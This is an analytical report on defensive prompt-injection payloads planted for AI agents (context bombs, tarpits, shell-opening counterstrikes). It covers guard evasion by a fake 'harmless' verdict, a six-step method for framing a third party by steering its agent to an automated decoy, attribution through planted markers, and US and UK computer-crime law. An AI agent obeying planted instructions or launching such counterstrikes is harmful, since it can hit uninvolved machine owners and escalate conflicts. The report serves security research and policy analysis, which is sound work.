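Some people also expect hostile text to push developers into building sturdier agents. Cao and colleagues give some support for this. When they added a fake verdict to a page's code that the page was harmless, the larger WebAgentGuard's detection rate fell from 85% to 23%. They trained their guard, WARD, on thousands of examples of this trick, and it then detected every attack. They also used another model to invent new attacks against WARD, and retrained it on those that got through.

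But the improvement came from the researchers' own laboratory attacks, which harmed nobody. Developers would learn less from text on the public web, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Training against planted commands also does little to keep classifiers from stopping a session because of its subject.

Successful payloads would also undermine the defence if they led developers to build agents that ignore planted text. Intruders could use those agents too, so payloads would stop working against them as well as against scrapers. Khodayari and colleagues instead see a need for a standard, enforceable way for sites to tell agents what access they allow. That would suit publishers who want to control crawlers, but it would not deter an intruder.

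### Measurements that would settle it

The first thing to measure is how often ordinary agents encounter planted text. A web archive shows how many pages contain it but not how many agents read those pages. Companies that run browsing and coding assistants could count encounters in their own records and publish totals without revealing what users did. Outsiders would struggle to measure this, because at the rate estimated above they would need about eight million page reads to expect one spoiled summary.

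Researchers could next measure the damage by replaying tasks in which an agent met planted text, with and without the text, and comparing completed tasks, cost and refusals. They should report results separately for text against crawlers, traps for intruders and malicious text, and compare the harm from planted text with the harm from filtering. The best guard in the WebArena test caused the loss of 0.25% of tasks. If planted text spoils far fewer than that, a guard like WARD would do more harm to ordinary work than the text itself, and planting would matter mainly as a reason for developers to install one.

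Researchers could test whether training against injections makes agents ignore honest warnings by giving a model the same tasks before and after that training. Some files would contain a true warning and others a planted command. Ideally, the trained model would obey fewer commands and heed just as many warnings. If a model heeded 90% of warnings before training, detecting a fall to 85% would take about 700 test cases in each condition.

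Reuse would be easier to check, because researchers could search malware archives such as VirusTotal for the strings Tracebit has published and note when each first appeared. Copies that appeared only after publication would suggest that attackers had taken them from Tracebit. Researchers could also search public comments and code for the strings to see whether anyone had used them against ordinary assistants.

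## Wrong attribution, legal responsibility and escalation

A defender who plants a payload decides how to treat an agent before encountering it, so they have to guess which machine it will act from, who operates it, and what the operator intends. They can get one of these right and the others wrong. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the attack came partly from an uninvolved customer's container, and the operator, OpenAI, meant no harm.

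| Mistake | If the payload halts the agent | If the payload opens a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine | Usually harmless, because no command runs there | The defender breaks into a stranger's computer |
| Wrong operator | The model provider may log the refusal against an innocent account | The defender may search, disable or publicly accuse the wrong party |
| Wrong intent | A developer or tester loses a session | The defender gains access to a harmless user's machine |

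If a defender got each of the three answers right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all three would be right 73% of the time. More than one shell in four would open on the wrong machine or for the wrong reason. A halting payload depends mainly on the guess about intent, so it would stop the wrong reader about one time in ten.

Mantis's trigger gives evidence only about intent, not about who owns the computer a visitor comes from.

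### Finding out who operates an agent

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the evidence needed to identify an agent's operator is split between two parties. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it. The company that hosts the model sees the account and the text the agent sends, but not what the agent does elsewhere.

Chocron and colleagues propose joining the two records with planted text that is not meant to change the agent's behaviour. An authorised body, such as a police force, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks model providers to search their logs from around then for the marker. A made-up reference number is enough if the operator isn't hiding. A criminal can rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, so for criminals the marker consists of ordinary features that the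 agent needs for its task, such as a page's subject and layout.

Each of these features is common, so the provider looks for sessions with at least *m* of the *k* features planted. If a feature appears by chance in a share *p* of sessions, independently of the others, the chance that an unrelated session matches is

Σⱼ₌ₘᵏ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

With nine features, a threshold of six and an assumed *p* of 10%, the chance of a false match is about 0.006% per session. If 10,000 sessions were running at the time, there would be 0.6 false matches on average. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list of candidates to investigate.

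The method covers only models that run on a provider's servers. If an intruder is using a stolen key, the method leads to the key's owner. It doesn't identify the machine or reveal anyone's intentions. It also requires a request to the provider and a search, which would take longer than an automatic counterstrike.

### Framing an uninvolved party

An attacker could also cause these mistakes deliberately, so that the defender's automatic response hits somebody else. With a decoy like Mantis's file server, the steps would be:

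1. The attacker finds a decoy that responds automatically, for example by touching it from a disposable machine.
2. The attacker chooses a third party whose agent reads text from strangers, such as a company whose coding agent handles public comments on its software.
3. The attacker posts a comment that sends the agent to the decoy, perhaps by describing it as a file server with a missing driver.
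4. The agent logs in anonymously and so meets the trigger condition. The decoy's log now contains a real login from the third party's machine.
5. The decoy sends its payload. A context bomb would end the agent's session, and a counterstrike would open the third party's machine to the defender.
6. The third party finds an intruder's shell that leads to the defender, while the defender has a log that leads to the third party. The attacker appears in neither record.

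An attacker who has already hijacked the third party's machine can skip the comment and log in from there.

Some firewalls block any address that appears to be scanning them. In an older trick, an attacker sends these firewalls packets forged to show a customer's address, so that they block the customer. A decoy that waits for a login before responding resists this trick, because forged packets can't normally complete one. Waiting for a login wouldn't protect against a steered agent, which makes a genuine connection from its own address.

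As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the whole framing chain, but researchers have shown several of its parts. *Cybersecurity AI* showed that text on a server can redirect a security agent, and Pasquini and colleagues showed that a decoy can make an agent open a shell. In both cases the text turned the agent against the machine it ran on, whereas framing requires the agent to log in to someone else's machine. The closest evidence for that step is a flaw that let a user point Amazon's automated penetration tester at domains the user didn't own. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (2026) raised the same worry about hack-back, but gave no example.

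Attackers have framed others to mislead investigators. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged traces pointing to North Korean hackers, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. That forgery had to fool human analysts, but a single login might be enough to misdirect an automatic counterstrike.

Framing has limited appeal, though, because an attacker who can steer the third party's agent can usually attack it directly. The comment that steers the agent could instead carry a context bomb or instructions to open a shell for the attacker. Sending the agent to the decoy mainly adds a false culprit, so it would suit an attacker who wants two organisations to blame each other.

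### What the computer crime laws prohibit

No court appears to have ruled on a defensive payload, so the general computer crime laws apply. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The UK equivalent is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. These are the most relevant offences:

| Offence | What a prosecutor must prove | Longest prison term for a first offence |
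|---|---|---|
| US, access: (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation that obtains information from a protected computer | 1 year, or 5 in cases such as commercial gain |
| US, transmission: (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation | 10 years if it causes a listed harm, such as a $5,000 loss; otherwise usually 1 |
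| US, access and damage: (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation that recklessly causes damage | 5 years if it causes a listed harm; otherwise 1 |
| UK, access: section 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that the person knows is unauthorised | 2 years |
| UK, impairment: section 3 | An act the person knows is unauthorised, with intent to impair a computer or recklessness about doing so | 10 years |

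The US Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A "protected computer" includes one that affects interstate or foreign commerce, even if it is abroad. Victims can sue within two years if they meet one of several conditions, the most relevant being losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Those losses can include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

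Neither law exempts victims who fight back. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it does not exempt private defenders. *On Hacking Back* (Schneier, 2025) quotes John Carlin, a former US Justice Department lawyer, who concludes that purely defensive measures are lawful "so long as they affect only the victim's system or data."

#### A refusal string in the defender's own decoy

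Under US law, a context bomb in the defender's own vault is probably the safest kind of payload for the defender, who gains no access to anyone else's computer. To prove the transmission offence, a prosecutor would have to argue that storing text there causes a transmission and that stopping an agent counts as damage. An essay in Lawfare argues that the phrase "knowingly causes the transmission" shouldn't cover changes people make to their own computing environment.

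The $5,000 threshold would also block many lawsuits. At $100 an hour, a halted session that wastes half an hour costs $50, so a decoy would have to stop about 100 outside sessions in a year. Sessions run by the company's own developers wouldn't count toward an outsider's total.

The legal answer is less certain if a thief copies the decoy to another machine. In *Cyber Offense* (2026), Raghavan, Engelking and Tang think a canary that keeps reporting after it is stolen could violate the CFAA. Carlin calls such devices a "grayer area" in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. A context bomb reports nothing, but it could still stop an agent that opens the stolen file on someone else's computer.

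The UK offence of impairment is broader because it covers temporary impairment, requires no minimum loss and counts "causing an act to be done" as doing it. But the act must be unauthorised, which under section 17 means that the person is not responsible for the computer concerned and does not have consent from anyone who is. A defender may put whatever they like in their own vault, so a prosecutor would have to focus on the effect on the agent's computer.

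The defence could reply that anyone who requests a value from a vault accepts what it contains. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court limited a similar argument, holding that an organisation's implied consent to receive email didn't extend to a flood of messages sent to disrupt its system. A defender, however, sends a context bomb only when a reader requests it, so a conviction seems unlikely, but defenders have less reassurance under UK law than under US law.

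#### A tarpit

An endless directory tree on the defender's own server is similar to a context bomb, though the agent's operator may pay more in model charges. Higher charges aren't obviously an impairment of a computer.

The risk grows when the payload gives the agent work to do on its own machine, such as cracking hashes. If that slowed other programs there, a US prosecutor could argue that the defender had intentionally impaired the system's availability. In the UK, recklessness would be enough, and it need not relate to any particular computer. A defender who expected to slow down a criminal's server but slowed down a clinic's would gain little by arguing that the clinic wasn't the target.

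#### A command on an uninvolved owner's machine

A counterstrike that gains access to a stranger's computer falls well within both laws. The defender intends to gain access, has no permission and obtains information, even if that is only the output of Mantis's test command. A defender might argue that the access was authorised because the agent opened the connection, but Raghavan and colleagues warn that authorisation obtained by deception may not count. An intruder on a hijacked machine also has no authority to grant access to it.

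Correctly identifying the attacker's machine wouldn't make the counterstrike lawful, because neither law excludes criminals' computers from protection. The owner of a wrongly targeted machine would be a more sympathetic victim and more likely to sue. At $100 an hour, the 50 hours of repair assumed earlier would cost $5,000, which is enough for a US lawsuit.

The defender may also face court in another country. UK law applies if the affected computer is in the UK, even if the defender isn't. The UK also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for these crimes, which could apply to a company that sells counterstrikes.

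The UK's planned reform of its cybercrime law seems unlikely to help. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the government announced amendments in May 2026, having promised a legal defence for security research. People briefed on the plans said the defence would leave most researchers in the same position as today. A company that broke into a stranger's computer would have a weaker claim to protection than those researchers.

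### Does the agent's obedience break the chain of responsibility?

A defender could argue that the planted text had no effect until somebody's agent chose to obey it. The agent's operator had decided to run a system that follows instructions in strangers' text, a weakness that security agencies have described publicly. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that users who delegate authority to an agent remain responsible for its foreseeable actions. In a partial parallel from criminal law, the House of Lords held in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) that a drug supplier had not caused a user's death, because the user had freely injected the drug.

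However, the rule in *Kennedy* protects the supplier because an informed adult made a free choice. A language model isn't a person in law, and a counterstrike works by deceiving it. A better comparison is the doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone who uses a child or a deceived person to commit a crime is treated as having committed it. A second Lawfare essay argues that manipulating an AI system can itself be a crime under the CFAA. In the UK, "causing an act to be done" seems to cover a command that the defender had an agent run.

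Other writers think the law leaves gaps. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, in Cornell Policy Review, describes indirect prompt injection in its subtitle as falling "through the cracks of cybercrime law". Two US law firms raised related questions after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a human who knowingly made such an intrusion would commit a crime, but that the question is harder for an agent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether the company running the agent could be liable. Both firms were considering agents whose operators hadn't wanted the break-in. Someone who writes a counterstrike intends what the agent does, so this uncertainty offers them little protection.

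The argument about delegation is strongest against a careless operator and might reduce that operator's compensation. It does not apply to the owner of a hijacked machine, who delegated nothing and may not know that an agent is running on it.

### Attempts to legalise hacking back

In 2017, US Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let victims go further. The bill would have reserved active defense techniques for qualified defenders "with a high degree of confidence in attribution", and it urged extreme caution about affecting intermediary computers or starting an escalatory cycle (U.S. Congress, 2017). A 2019 version repeated those warnings (U.S. Congress, 2019). According to The Cipher Brief, neither version reached a floor vote.

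Even this bill wouldn't have protected a Mantis counterstrike that hit an uninvolved owner's machine. One draft in the National Security Archive defines an intermediary computer as one that the attacker has used to launch or disguise an attack but doesn't own or control. As CircleID summarises the bill, defenders could plant bait to identify an intruder, but the bait could not destroy data, impair a computer's operation or create a back door. Defenders could access an attacker's US computer for limited purposes, but could not intentionally break into an intermediary's.

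More recent proposals give the government control over the targets. Risky Business' *America Wants to Hack the Planet* contrasts the 2019 bill, which would have let any US victim hack back, with the 2025 Scam Farms bill, which requires the president to identify the target groups. On 15 July 2026, Representative Tim Burchett and Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to let the president commission private hackers. Burchett's office (2026) presented it as a revival of letters of marque, which once authorised private ships to seize enemy vessels.

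President Trump went further in a memorandum of 12 August. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) sets up a programme that lets vetted companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers on the government's behalf. Officials must review each operation and approve it in writing. A company that finds it has hit an American's system must stop, limit the effects and notify the programme, and the government may require it to post a bond of at least $1 million.

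An automatic counterstrike doesn't fit this programme, because nobody can approve an operation against a machine that hasn't touched the decoy yet. Companies outside the programme gain no new right to hack back. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) warns that even companies inside it could face civil suits and foreign criminal law, and that operations could pass through a hosting provider's systems without the provider's knowledge. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that payment and legal protection for the companies were still unresolved in mid-October.

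### When the relay is in another country

International law sometimes permits a state to break an obligation in order to make another state stop breaking its own. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. Under Article 49 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the injured state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert account of how international law applies to cyber operations, adds that only states may take them. A company that hacks back on its own behalf can't use this justification.

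Suppose hackers working for state A attack a ministry in state C through a server in state B. If C damages the server, it can't justify the damage to B by A's wrongdoing. B may have no connection to the attack beyond the server's location. Under the commission's commentary, countermeasures may incidentally affect third states, but here C would be acting directly on a computer in B's territory. B might bear some responsibility if it knew about the attack and failed to act. Otherwise C would have to ask B for help or claim necessity, which requires a grave and imminent threat to an essential interest.

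States disagree about whether every intrusion into a foreign computer is unlawful. The UK, for example, has said it doesn't recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. But a state that relies on Article 49 takes the risk of being wrong about who was responsible.

Governments may also have to answer for the companies they authorise. Eichensehr's *Would the United States Be Responsible for Private Hacking?* raised this issue about the 2017 bill, which would have let private victims act. The case is easier to make under the 2026 programme, because companies act only on behalf of the US government and under its supervision. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, conduct that a state directs or controls counts as its own.

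### Two earlier interventions that hurt bystanders

No published case shows a defensive payload hitting the wrong party's machine, so the closest evidence predates AI agents. On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later another worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It was programmed to delete itself on 1 January 2004 or after 120 days. Welchia also scanned for new machines so heavily that its traffic clogged networks. In September the US State Department shut down its network for nine hours to deal with the infection.

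Welchia generally removed the right program, but it did harm because it changed and restarted computers whose purposes its author didn't know. A defender with a shell on a stranger's server could make the same mistake. But Welchia copied itself from machine to machine, whereas a payload in a decoy takes effect only when an agent reads it, so one bad counterstrike wouldn't normally spread.

No-IP gives a fixed internet name to computers whose addresses change, and criminals used some of its names to control malware. In June 2014, a federal court in Nevada let Microsoft take over more than 20 of No-IP's domains without No-IP present. Microsoft planned to block about 18,000 malicious names and pass the rest of the traffic through, but its servers did not do this reliably. No-IP said that about 4 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error,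 returned the domains within days and settled with No-IP in July.

On those figures, about one name in 220 was malicious. Microsoft's list of targets may have been sound, but its response affected everyone who shared the service. A defender who blocks a relay's address, or damages a cloud server that several customers share, creates the same kind of problem on a smaller scale. The comparison is weaker for a context bomb, which affects only the agents that read it. The comparison also understates one danger of a counterstrike, because No-IP knew at once who had acted and could negotiate, while the owner of a laptop that a defender secretly accesses may never find out.

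### How a counterstrike could escalate

The best-documented danger is retaliation. In 2006 an anti-spam company, Blue Security, had its customers' computers send complaints to spammers' websites. A spammer responded by flooding the company with traffic. When Blue Security redirected its website to a blog-hosting service, the flood knocked out that service too, and the company soon closed. Raghavan and colleagues describe Chinese hackers attacking the FBI and its partners during an operation against the group Flax Typhoon. The hackers stopped when they realised they were attacking the FBI, but a private company doesn't have that deterrent.

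Automatic responses on both sides could speed up escalation. An attacker could program an agent's harness to treat a hostile payload as an attack and strike back at the server that sent it. If the defender's software then treated that strike as a new intrusion, the two could exchange several rounds before anyone checked. If the attacker were working through a hijacked machine, the exchange would take place on a bystander's computer. Nobody has reported such an exchange, so this is conjecture. Even *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025), which favours quiet intelligence-gathering over counterattack, warns that a target may mistake the intelligence-gathering for an active intrusion.

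A state could also see a counterstrike as an attack by another state. The shell might open on a government server that a criminal had hijacked, or on a machine used by a state's own hackers. Under the August memorandum, officials assume that a foreign group isn't run by a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that this definition can cover criminal groups with state support. If the assumption is wrong, a company acting for the United States would be hacking another government's operatives. The programme's directors can't approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force, but a government that finds an intruder on its network may not know that. No published case shows a defensive payload causing such a confrontation.

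Most payloads in use give attackers little reason to escalate. Tracebit's context bombs stay in the customer's own account, and an intruder whose agent stops will probably restart it, change models or move on, as after any failed attack. A tarpit on the defender's own server is slightly more provocative because it costs the attacker money.

That reply doesn't cover payloads that affect systems other than the defender's. A counterstrike may start as a line of text in the defender's decoy, but it opens a shell on somebody else's computer. The same applies to a tarpit that sends an agent to scan other networks.
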